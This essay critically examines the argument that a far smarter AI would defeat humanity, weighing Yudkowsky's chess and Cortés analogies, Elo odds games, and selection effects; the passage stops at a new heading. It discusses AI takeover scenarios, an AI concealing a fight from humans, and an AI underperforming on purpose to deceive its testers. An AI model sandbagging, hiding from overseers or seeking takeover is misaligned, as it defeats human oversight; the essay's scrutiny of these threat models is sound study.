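# Would a much smarter agent get what it wants? Judging the argument and its analogies from chess and conquest

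## The claim, where it comes from and what it can mean

People who warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe often rely on the claim that an agent much smarter than its opponents will probably achieve its goals even when they oppose them. Here the agent is a superintelligence, an AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and the opponents are humanity. The claim is one link in a longer argument, which also requires that somebody build such an AI and that the AI have goals people would resist. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky put aside the debate over whether AI systems would form hostile motives, supposed that "for some weird reason" they did, and asked what would happen next.

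Most people meet the claim through a comparison. In a TIME article of 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humanity would likely suffer "a total loss" if it faced a hostile superhuman intelligence. He compared the contest to a 10-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus fighting Homo sapiens. Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any human. Australopithecus was a genus of small-brained relatives of humans that died out roughly two million years ago.

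The two sides differ in a different way in each comparison. The child and Stockfish start with identical pieces, so skill alone decides the game. People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people now, and would lose because they lacked a thousand years of accumulated knowledge, machinery and population. Only the last pair differ in the brain itself, and they differ in nearly everything else too.

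Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. According to the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Miles concluded from this that working through the details of a fight with an AI is pointless, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Other writers prefer analogies to conquest, especially Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs.

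In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, devoted a chapter titled *We'd Lose* to the claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They discuss how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technology. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". They think it is hard to predict how a conflict with a superintelligence would unfold but easy to predict who would win, just as anybody can predict that Stockfish will beat a human without knowing the moves in advance.

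### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A natural objection to the claim is that nobody can describe how the AI would win. Yudkowsky answered this in a 2008 blog post, *Belief in Intelligence*, long before the TIME article, and later versions of the argument mostly repeat his answer.

He starts by imagining an observer who plays chess badly and is watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The observer can only guess that Kasparov will make whichever move looks best to an amateur, and would guess the same move for Mr. G in the same position. So believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change any prediction about moves, and the belief might seem empty.

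Yudkowsky argues that the belief that Kasparov is the better player has content because it changes the prediction of how the game will end. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G. Believing that Kasparov is better means putting more probability on a win for him than on the other two outcomes, and the better the observer thinks he is, the more probability a win gets. A win for Kasparov covers a vast number of positions, but the prediction can still fail, which is all that a belief needs in order to have content.

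It can be much easier to predict who will win a chess game than to predict its exact course. Suppose a game could go in a million equally likely ways, and Kasparov wins in 900,000 of them. A guess that he wins has a 90% chance of being right, while a guess at the exact course of the game has a one in a million chance. Real chess has far more possible games, and some are much likelier than others, but the chance that Kasparov wins is still the combined chance of all the games he wins.

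Yudkowsky's other example is a lift to the airport. A friend drives through a city the passenger has never seen, and the passenger can't predict which way the car will turn at each crossing. The passenger still expects to arrive, and would be just as confident if the drive began in a different part of town. To justify that confidence, the passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, knows the city, and plans well enough to get there, but doesn't need to know any of the streets.

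Yudkowsky and Soares restate the point on their book's website, in an answer headed *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* They write that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. They add that the stronger player knows more of the consequences of the rules than the weaker one, so when Stockfish makes a move that its opponent can't make sense of, the opponent has learned something, usually bad, about the position.

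One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows that it ends up in the hole, and asked, "is gravity really such a genius?" Others replied that someone who knows how the ball tends to bounce at each point can work out from that alone that it will end at the bottom. A table of probabilities for each of Kasparov's choices would not be enough to predict the outcome, they argued, because the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

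Another commenter gave the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The commenter saw nothing remarkable about Kasparov or the driver either, because all control systems behave this way. Observers trust Kasparov because of his record against other masters, the commenter argued: "Knowing that he can, we can predict that he will."

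The thermostat example shows that predicting an outcome from a goal requires assuming enough power to reach it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C if the heater is big enough, but not if all the windows are open in January, however well the thermostat works. Likewise, the driver gets to the airport unless the only bridge is closed. Yudkowsky includes this condition when he says he anticipates that Kasparov "is powerful enough to get there". The argument depends on the condition, but he assumes it in the post. Kasparov's career of tournament games is evidence that he meets it, but there is no such record for an AI opposed by all of humanity.

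So the post does answer the complaint it was written to answer. "Nobody can tell me how it would win, so it wouldn't" is a bad argument, and it would be just as bad coming from the ten-year-old. But the post cannot establish the premise that the AI would be strong enough. Not knowing the route also matters more outside chess. Chess players know that wins are possible from the starting position, because people win from it every day. The two sides of the AI debate disagree partly about whether any route leads from a program in a data centre to control over the world.

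### Two readings of the claim

In this debate, "smart" has at least two meanings, and whether being smart makes an agent strong enough to get what it wants depends a good deal on which meaning we use.

A 2026 forum essay, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, settles the matter by definition. It translates the Latin roots of "intelligence" as "choose between", and from there defines intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose what happens and keep choosing it despite obstacles and active opposition. On this definition, building something more intelligent than humans is the same as giving up control over it, and "there are no extra argument steps necessary".

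On this definition the reasoning is valid. If somebody builds an agent that gets its way whatever humans do, humans will not stop it. But we learn nothing about machines from this. We could also define a "master key" as a key that opens every lock and conclude that no lock can resist one, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone can make such a key. The question is then whether an agent of this kind will ever exist. A high score in mathematics or programming doesn't settle that, because those tests don't measure the ability to prevail over opponents.

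Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, describes running into the same problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he gave a common answer, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

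Patel then tries the alternative, defining intelligence as something like skill with abstract concepts. How strongly intelligence is connected to power then becomes an empirical question, and Patel thinks the connection is weak. "The physicists are not running the world", he writes. One reader replied that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of copies that pursue the same goals. Whether or not the reader is right, this is the proper kind of reply, because it addresses what such a system could do without redefining intelligence.

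Yudkowsky and Soares give a definition that falls somewhere between these two. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine. Rockets, electric motors and hamsters have little in common on the inside, but all are engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that predicts what will happen and steers events toward some outcome is an intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are happy for others to use a different definition.

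The predicting half is easy to measure without bringing in power at all. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend scoring a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability that he or she gave to whatever then happened, because this rule rewards honesty. Take somebody who really thinks that rain has an 80 percent chance. Reporting 80 percent earns an expected score of

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50,$$

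while exaggerating to 99 percent earns

$$0.8\ln 0.99 + 0.2\ln 0.01 \approx -0.93,$$

which is worse. A prisoner in a locked cell could get an excellent score on such a test, and would still be in the cell.

Steering is harder to separate from power. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Stockfish, which steers chessboards toward checkmate better than any individual human, whatever the human tries "short of turning Stockfish off". The comparison is a fair measure of skill because the rules give both players the same pieces. If one player started with more, a good result might come from good choices or from the starting position, and we couldn't tell which from the result alone. Similarly, we can know that an engine is very efficient without knowing whether it can pull a particular train up a particular hill.

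A commenter on the 2008 post suggested a way to tell intelligence and wealth apart, which is to imagine the same agent in different surroundings. Whatever the agent keeps is intelligence, and the rest is wealth. Stalin, alone and unrecognised in a foreign city, would have kept all his cunning but lost nearly all his power. The commenter admitted that the distinction is less clear when a mind depends on something outside it, such as a food or a drug. AIs normally have this kind of dependence. A program given ten times as many chips may well make better choices. It seems most useful to call the chips a resource and count the better choices as skill.

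With both meanings in circulation, an argument can begin with one and finish with the other:

1. Future AI systems will be far more intelligent than humans.
2. Intelligence is the ability to get what one wants despite opposition.
3. So future AI systems will get what they want despite human opposition.

The usual evidence for the first line comes from examinations, programming tasks and games, so "intelligent" there means skilled. The second line is the definition under which Stalin counts as a genius. Each line is defensible by itself, but the conclusion follows only if "intelligent" means the same thing in both. In that case, one of the lines needs much more support than it has received.

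The slide occurs in *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* itself, which makes the claim true by definition and then supports it with skill ratings from Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The essay assumes that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. On that assumption, a player rated around 14,000, the top of the scale, who joined an otherwise even game at the 2,000 level would have odds of 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1, of winning. These ratings measure skill in a game that gives both teams the same start. Neither they nor the definition can show that something with a very high rating would win against any opposition whatever, which is what the definition requires of an intelligent agent.

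*The super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, another forum post, finds the same looseness in what company leaders say about their products. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called ChatGPT "more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted systems better than all humans at everything. The post argues that being more powerful, better at tasks and more intelligent are different things, since a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic without being more intelligent than anyone. AI Frontiers' summary of the book is a milder case. It describes a superintelligence as "by definition" beyond human cognitive abilities, and says in the same sentence that it would run rings around humanity, which is a prediction rather than part of the definition.

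Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating the Stalin example as a refutation of the empirical claim, which also changes the meaning of "intelligence". The example shows that one popular definition of intelligence has strange results, not that an agent with extraordinary skill at reasoning and planning would be weak. Evidence from chess, war and business bears only on the empirical claim, in which intelligence means skill at reasoning and planning, and that skill may or may not bring power.

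### How strong a claim, and under what conditions

The empirical claim comes in several strengths, and people who argue about it are often defending one and attacking another.

1. *It could win.* There is some realistic chance that a much smarter agent would get its way. One plausible route is enough to support this, and a person who is deciding whether to build the agent might find even a chance of a few percent decisive.
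2. *It would probably win.* The chance is better than even. A plausible route no longer suffices, because the question is how often such routes work and how often opponents block them.
3. *It would almost certainly win.* The chance is something like 95 or 99 percent. Now every way in which the weaker side might prevail has to be improbable, including luck and the stronger side's own mistakes.
4. *It would win from any starting position.* However little the smarter agent has at the beginning, and however much its opponents have, skill makes up the difference.

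Yudkowsky commits himself to the second of these when he writes of the "likely result" of a confrontation. He uses stronger language elsewhere in the TIME article, calling the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions. That sentence covers the whole argument, including the claim that the AI would have hostile goals, so it implies a very high probability for each step. The 2025 book's talk of easy calls also belongs with the third version.

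Hardly anyone states the fourth version outright, but titotal thinks Miles and others need something close to it, because they hold that the enormous imbalance of resources between humanity and a new AI would not matter. Taken literally, the fourth version is false. A bare king cannot give checkmate, so Stockfish with only a king cannot beat a beginner who has all the pieces. titotal generalises that at some level of imbalance the task is too hard for any intelligence. That seems right, but a defender of the claim can accept it and reply that a real AI's disadvantage would fall well short of that level. Most of the serious disagreement is about where the level lies.

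Judging any of the first three versions requires fixing some conditions, starting with the skill gap, or how much better one side is than the other at choosing actions in the contest at hand. Writers who seem to agree have very different gaps in mind. In TIME, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine "an entire alien civilization" that thinks at millions of times human speed. According to AI Frontiers, he and Soares also suggest that an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would be enough, since it could work faster, without breaks, and could copy itself almost at once, while a new human adult takes about twenty years. In the 2026 forum essay, the AI needs only to make slightly more consistent decisions than any combination of humans could, on the theory that small advantages accumulate. Someone could reasonably believe the claim for the alien civilization and reject it for the moderate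 genius. It also matters a lot whether the AI has to be better than any one human or than all of humanity working together.

The resources on each side matter as much. These are everything other than skill that helps a side win, such as soldiers, money, weapons, allies, legal rights and time. The moderate genius of the book is supposed to prevail largely through its copies and its working hours, which are closer to extra soldiers than to extra cleverness. titotal considers the opposite starting point, an AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers and has the world's armies against it. However smart it was, such an AI would find it difficult to stop a missile already on its way to its server farm.

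Readers of titotal's post objected that a superintelligence would keep humans from learning that there was a fight until it had already secured victory, and that "detecting deceit is a battle of brains". The claim therefore also depends on what the opponents know. The chess analogy leaves this out, because both players can see the board and know that they are playing. The claim is much harder to defend if humans are aware of the contest from the start than if they find out at the end. But hiding from humans is itself one of the harder contests, and assuming that the AI can hide perfectly means assuming that it has already won that contest.

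Time works in a similar way. An agent that can wait thirty years may gather resources it lacks today, though its opponents may do the same. An agent that must act before somebody replaces it next month has fewer options.

Finally, the claim needs a definition of what counts as getting what the agent wants. In chess, the rules define winning. An AI might want something modest, such as to keep running for another week, or it might need a takeover, meaning lasting control that the rest of the world can no longer reverse. Yudkowsky writes of the death of every human. The 2026 essay includes either killing people or "substantively" depowering them, which is considerably easier to bring about. If an agent regularly gets small things past its opponents, that is evidence of some skill, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that the agent could take over.

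### Elo ratings and odds games

Much of the appeal of chess in this debate is that it puts numbers on two of these conditions. The number for skill is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, who devised it. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score in a game between them is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so the expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half. If a player rated 1,900 faces one rated 1,500, the exponent is −1 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over eleven games, the stronger player should score about ten points and the weaker player one. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of their expected scores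 by ten. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, published in CHANCE, starts from the premise that a 400-point lead makes a player ten times more likely to win.

The number 400 has no deep significance. University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) trace the number to the US Chess Federation's existing practice of sorting players into classes 200 points wide. It was tempting to let a gap of one class give the stronger player an expected score of 75 percent. For an exact fit, 200 would have to be 0.477 times the scaling number, since $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.477$. Rounding 0.477 to one half makes the scaling number 400, and a 200-point gap then gives an expected score of 76 percent instead of 75. FIDE, the international chess federation, calls the scale arbitrary in its regulations (2023).

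An expected score doesn't show how often a player loses, which matters when the stakes are high. A player who scores 0.75 might win three games in four and lose the fourth, or win half the games and draw the rest, never losing. Expected scores are also less reliable when the rating gap is very large. The formula gives the weaker player about 0.01 at a gap of 800 points and 0.001 at 1,200, whereas FIDE's table lists 1.0 and .00 for every gap above 735 points. titotal reasonably calls the estimates for such mismatches "somewhat crude", since it takes thousands of games to tell one chance in a thousand from one in five thousand.

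A rating is also calculated from a player's results, without examining how the player thinks. The two readings of the claim therefore arise here too, because "the higher-rated player usually wins" is close to true by definition. It still has some content, because the formula uses old results to predict new ones, including results between players who have never met. If A is a ten-to-one favourite over B, and B over C, the formula makes A a hundred-to-one favourite over C, which could be wrong. But all these predictions are about games in which both sides begin with a full set of pieces.

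Players can also vary resources with an odds game, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Chess players have long used such handicaps to make lopsided games interesting. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, and each side starts with 39 points, excluding the king. At "odds of a queen", the stronger player starts without a queen and so has 30.

An odds game sets skill directly against resources, and the Elo formula can express the exchange. Suppose that the missing piece costs stronger player A as much as a loss of $h$ rating points would. A's expected score becomes

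$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B + h - R_A)/400}},$$

which is exactly one half when the rating gap equals $h$. So if two players of known strength come out even at knight odds, the gap between their ratings is what a knight is worth in skill, at least for players of about their level. The value of $h$ cannot be worked out from the rules of chess. People have to play the games and count.

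## What an analogy can establish and what it cannot

We can learn what a knight is worth in chess by counting odds games, but applying that to a conflict between an AI and humanity requires an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such an argument. A source resembles a target in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target also has that feature or something like it. In this debate, the source is a chess game or a war, the target is a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, and the further feature is that the more skilful side won.

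Philosophers have no accepted rule for telling good arguments by analogy from bad ones. Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences doesn't work, because a similarity can be irrelevant to the conclusion, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logic as sameness of length among line segments: if A matches B then B matches A, and if B also matches C then A matches C. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with gathering. Likewise, however many similarities or differences there are between an AI and Cortés, they affect the strength of the analogy only if some of them are relevant to why he won.

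Whether an analogy succeeds also depends on how much it is supposed to prove. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that they had inhabitants too. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found the argument suggestive because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about what else might matter. Reid was asking people to take the idea seriously, which they could do without giving life on other planets any particular probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises distinguishing arguments that a hypothesis is worth taking seriously from arguments that give it a probability. People who bring up Stockfish or Cortés often have an argument of the first kind, but they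 or their readers treat it as establishing a probability.

### Four things a comparison might show

Suppose a ten-year-old swam across a river last August. Someone might cite this to support at least four different claims about a second swimmer, and those claims need very different amounts of evidence.

| What the comparison might show | What it takes | In the river example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is possible | One real case | People can swim across this river |
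| A lower bound on what an agent can do | One real case, an agent at least as able, and conditions at least as good | An Olympic swimmer could cross it in August |
| How often the outcome occurs | All the attempts or a fair sample of them, failures included | Of 40 people who tried, 12 got across |
| Which outcome will occur this time | A frequency from cases that are alike in what matters, or a good model of the new case, and knowledge of what the agent wants | She will be on the far bank on Friday evening |

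We can test any comparison by asking which of these statements it concludes and whether there is evidence for that statement. One good case and a lower bound can substantially support the weakest claim, that a superintelligence *could* win, but not the stronger ones.

Showing that something is possible achieves little unless somebody has denied it. Scott Alexander makes this point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is annoyed by critics who argue that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine, but he notices that his own side does much the same. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to get one. Alexander had enjoyed that story as a warning against overconfidence, but he now thinks a single case is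 only a weak reason even for humility, since you can be very confident that you won't win the lottery although somebody does.

### The lower-bound inference

A lower bound says more than that something is possible, and defenders of the claim can get one from the same single case. The inference goes like this:

1. A side with a certain skill advantage got what it wanted against opposition.
2. In the same conditions, a side with a greater advantage would do at least as well.
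3. A superintelligence would have a greater advantage over humanity.
4. So in those conditions, a superintelligence could do at least as much.

We can write $p(a, c)$ for the chance that a side with skill advantage $a$ gets what it wants in conditions $c$, where the conditions include both sides' resources, what the opponents know, and the time available. One success shows that $p(a, c)$ is greater than zero. If more skill never hurts, then for any greater advantage $a'$,

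$$p(a', c) \ge p(a, c) > 0.$$

A lower bound is only as informative as the evidence behind it. Here the bound is only "greater than zero", but it would be 30% if we knew that 30% of such attempts had succeeded. The inequality also has the same $c$ on both sides, so it doesn't cover $p(a', c')$, which is what people want to know, where $c'$ stands for the conditions that an AI would face. If a child can swim across a river in August, an Olympic swimmer can too, but that doesn't show that she can cross in April, when the river is in flood.

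Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from three conquests of the early 1500s. He infers that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, with few resources and only somewhat better technology and cunning. He cautiously concludes that a small AI doing the same in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people tend to think. The conquerors' small advantage in skill helps his argument, because an AI has more room to exceed it.

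The inference assumes that more skill never hurts, but it can, because opponents react to skill. A decent argument for the assumption is that a better player can always choose to play like a worse one, so at worst the extra skill goes unused. An old puzzle shows how skill can hurt anyway. Three people fight a duel. One never misses, one hits four times in five, and one hits half the time. They draw lots for the order and fire in turn until only one is alive. The two better shots aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest danger, and the worst shot misses on purpose until one of them is dead. The perfect shot survives 30% of the time, the four-in-five shot 18% and the worst shot 52%.

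The perfect marksman would do better by pretending to be a hopeless shot, but only if nobody had seen him shoot. An AI has a similar problem if its developers measure its abilities and put tighter limits on the systems that do best. It might underperform on purpose, but the argument then depends on its deceiving its testers as well as winning.

A more intelligent agent can also lack something that the less intelligent agent had. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that a single human with no education and no help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees feed themselves in the forest and humans are smarter, but it doesn't follow that a human alone there would get enough to eat. Humans do well because they inherit tools and knowledge from other humans. So "at least as able" has to mean at least as able at everything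 the task requires, and an AI that reasons brilliantly might still lack something Cortés had, such as hands.

The inference also assumes that the conditions of the conquests carry over. When readers stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew it after reading three long histories. If the caveat is right, and small forces succeed only against empires in the middle of an epidemic or a civil war, then the bound holds for a world in comparable trouble, but we can't apply it to ours in an ordinary year.

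No two cases share all their conditions, so a critic can always find a difference. The philosopher Mary Hesse sensibly required that the target not be known to lack any property or cause essential to the outcome in the source. It matters, for example, that an AI runs on electricity that people could switch off, because Cortés's soldiers had no such dependence. Differences can also favour the AI, which, unlike Cortés, could make a thousand copies of itself if it had enough computers.

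### What a lower bound leaves open

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky called one scenario a "lower-bound model". In it, the AI orders custom-made molecules by email and persuades some unsuspecting person to mix them. The mixture becomes the start of a factory for microscopic machines, which multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He meant that a superintelligence would have at least this option, and probably better ones that he isn't smart enough to think of, rather than that events would follow this sequence.

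A reply titled *Contra EY* notes that Yudkowsky gives no explicit timeline, though he implies that it would all happen quickly, and that he doesn't find the exact method very interesting. As a complaint about a lower bound, this is half fair. A lower bound doesn't need to include a method or a date, just as "she can swim at least a mile" doesn't tell us when she will next swim. But that means nobody should infer a date from it, and the speed matters a good deal to whether people would have time to respond.

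Another difference is that Kokotajlo's bound starts from a real event, Cortés's capture of Tenochtitlan, while Yudkowsky's relies on microscopic machines that nobody has built, so it rests on theoretical work about what physics allows. The forum post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* investigates whether these machines are a deadly threat or a dead end, with help from a professor at Nottingham on the experimental side of mechanosynthesis, which means building molecules by pushing atoms into place. If machines like these can't work, this lower bound fails. A defender can reply that the AI would find some other way. It might, but being confident that there is always some other way assumes the claim that the scenario was supposed to support.

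Even a sound lower bound can't establish what happens to the losers. Kokotajlo uses "successful" to mean only that the conquerors achieved their goals, and their goals differed. Cortés and Pizarro set out to take over whole empires. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, wanted to hold strategic ports and shut others out of the trade, so he took ports without trying to conquer the empires he fought. All three succeeded, but what happened to the people they defeated depended on what each conqueror wanted.

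In chess we know what each player is trying to do, because the rules give both the same goal. Lawfare, discussing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that they describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win when it defends its pieces and lays traps. They also predict that companies will struggle to steer the goals of a superintelligence. If they are right, we won't know what a superintelligence is steering toward, as we do with Stockfish. An AI that got everything it wanted might kill people, rule them, or take what it needed and leave them alone. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes an AI with no wish to spare us, since it describes how an AI would kill everyone "if it didn't want to not do that". He has separate arguments for expecting such an AI, but Stockfish's wins don't support them.

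Attempts to estimate the risks from AI show a gap between losing control and dying. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared the arrival of superhuman AI with several kinds of earlier event, including the rise of new species, major inventions and defective products. Averaging them in different ways, he estimated a 0.03% to 4% chance of human extinction by 2070. He also estimated that AI would come to control 16% to 26% of humanity's present resources. He acknowledges that these figures are rough, and the second is a share rather than a probability. Still, anyone who infers "we would die" directly from "it would win" is overlooking a large difference.

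Sceptics of the claim make the opposite mistake when they treat a failure as an upper limit. Expeditions to Everest failed for three decades, some of them losing climbers, before Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit in 1953. The inequality above gives only a lower bound on how often a better AI would succeed. If an AI with advantage $a$ almost never succeeds, that bound is close to zero, and we learn almost nothing about a better one. So when a present-day system fails to get around its controls, we learn only about that system.

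We can infer from a weaker agent's failure that a stronger one would fail too when we can show that skill couldn't have removed the obstacle. Inventors failed for centuries to build perpetual motion machines, and a cleverer inventor would have done no better, because physics rules such machines out. Likewise, Stockfish can't checkmate with a bare king, however well it plays.

### Illustrations and evidence

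Some defenders reply that they never meant the comparisons as evidence. They say the argument is a general one about capable agents with conflicting goals, and chess and Cortés just help people picture it. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a forum post that collects such comparisons, usefully distinguishes between mentioning two things only as members of a general class and using a comparison to support a conclusion. Its example of the second kind is the argument that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. This works only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the relevant ways.

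Carlsmith uses an analogy properly, as an illustration. He reports the popular argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing deliberate to shape human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. He then argues, without the analogy, that intelligent agents can be an extremely powerful force for changing their surroundings, and that we should wonder how well we could control more of that force.

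We can test whether a comparison is only an illustration by deleting it and seeing whether the argument gets weaker. Deleting the chimpanzees would not weaken Carlsmith's argument, but deleting humans would, because he supports his general claim by pointing to our own impact on the Earth. Miles's example of the amateur and the grandmaster would be only an illustration if we had independent grounds for thinking that a superior opponent always wins, but he seems to be using the example as the grounds.

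Comparisons also have legitimate uses that don't involve this inference. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz found that authors often use the comparison in ways that don't need close similarity, such as to borrow concepts like deterrence or to make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss. The common objection that AI and nuclear technology are too different doesn't affect those uses. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because of some difference between the technologies. But a comparison can help people think of possibilities without showing which one to expect.

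Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, thinks that people keep treating analogies that show an outcome is possible as evidence that it is likely. His best example comes from an interview in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young and "tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why the comparison is to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee proves that a well-raised creature could turn on its owner, but anyone who thinks AIs are likely to do so has to explain why they resemble chimpanzees more than dogs. The vivid image makes it easy to forget that nobody has explained this. He adds that the same people quickly see what is wrong with comparing AI to Google Maps. He would prefer detailed arguments about AI itself.

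One reader replied that Barnett had no such argument himself. In the same post, Barnett had described a future of helpful AIs integrated into society and called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps" and thought an open analogy was better because everybody can at least see what the argument is. The reply shows how hard Barnett's advice is to follow when the systems in question don't exist yet, though it doesn't show that he contradicted himself, because he had labelled his description a picture and not an argument.

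The reply doesn't answer Barnett's complaint about selective choice, though, and that complaint applies to contests of power as much as to pets. For every success like Cortés's, there may be a better-equipped expedition that failed. The complaint applies less to comparisons with chess, because anyone can count all the games, including the ones that the stronger player lost.

### Three famous successes

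A selection effect is an error that arises when we look at cases chosen for how they ended. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, for example, lists thirteen ways superintelligence might go wrong and gives precedents for each in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm. This is a reasonable way to show that each pattern is real, but we can't use these precedents to estimate how often such patterns lead to harm, because the paper includes only cases in which they did.

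How much damage this does depends on how many cases the writer had to choose from, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader considers two possibilities equally likely: small, skilful forces that attack much larger opponents win half the time, or they win one time in ten. A writer then describes three famous victories.

If the writer picked three attempts at random, the chance that all three were victories is $0.5^3 = 0.125$ on the first possibility and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ on the second. If all three were victories, then by Bayes' rule the reader should multiply the odds in favor of the first possibility by the ratio of these chances, which is 125. Even odds become 125 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

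Now suppose that the writer went looking for victories, and would have told three such stories whenever history contained at least three. The reader learns nothing about the other attempts. Then the relevant chance is that of *at least* three victories among all $N$ attempts:

$$P(\text{at least } 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{N}{k} q^k (1-q)^{N-k},$$

where $q$ is the rate of success.

| Attempts to choose from | Chance of at least three victories if half succeed | Chance if one in ten succeeds | Reader's probability that half succeed |
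|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.0086 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 0.9998 | 0.323 | 75.6% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 50.05% |

The three stories are still excellent evidence if there were five attempts, but practically worthless if there were a hundred, because a hundred attempts would almost certainly produce three victories even if nine in ten failed. Alexander reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that if you know somebody is deliberately looking for pro-Russian arguments, hearing that Russia has good tanks should change your view by "almost zero".

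Starting from a different probability doesn't turn three victories from a hundred attempts into evidence for the higher success rate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the views of the investor Marc Andreessen, including that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Someone of that temperament might start by giving the higher rate only a 10% chance. Three victories from five attempts should still raise that to about 87%, while three from a hundred would leave it at 10%. If the reader then learned that the other 97 attempts had all failed, the three victories would be part of overwhelming evidence for the lower rate.

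So the argument from conquest depends heavily on how many attempts there were. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection and denies that he cherry-picked. He says his three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades and didn't have many failures for each success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have tried and failed. He also says he hadn't heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. He already had Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from around the same time, then looked for one and found it.

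A prediction that comes true is stronger evidence than a story picked in hindsight, but Kokotajlo was looking for a success and would presumably have kept looking if the first candidate had lost. He also began his search with Spain and Portugal in the early 1500s because the victories had made that time and place famous. Someone who started from every small, well-armed expedition in history would have a much larger $N$. The table also treats the attempts as independent, but Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. If so, their victories should count as somewhat less than two independent successes.

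## Chess between equal sides

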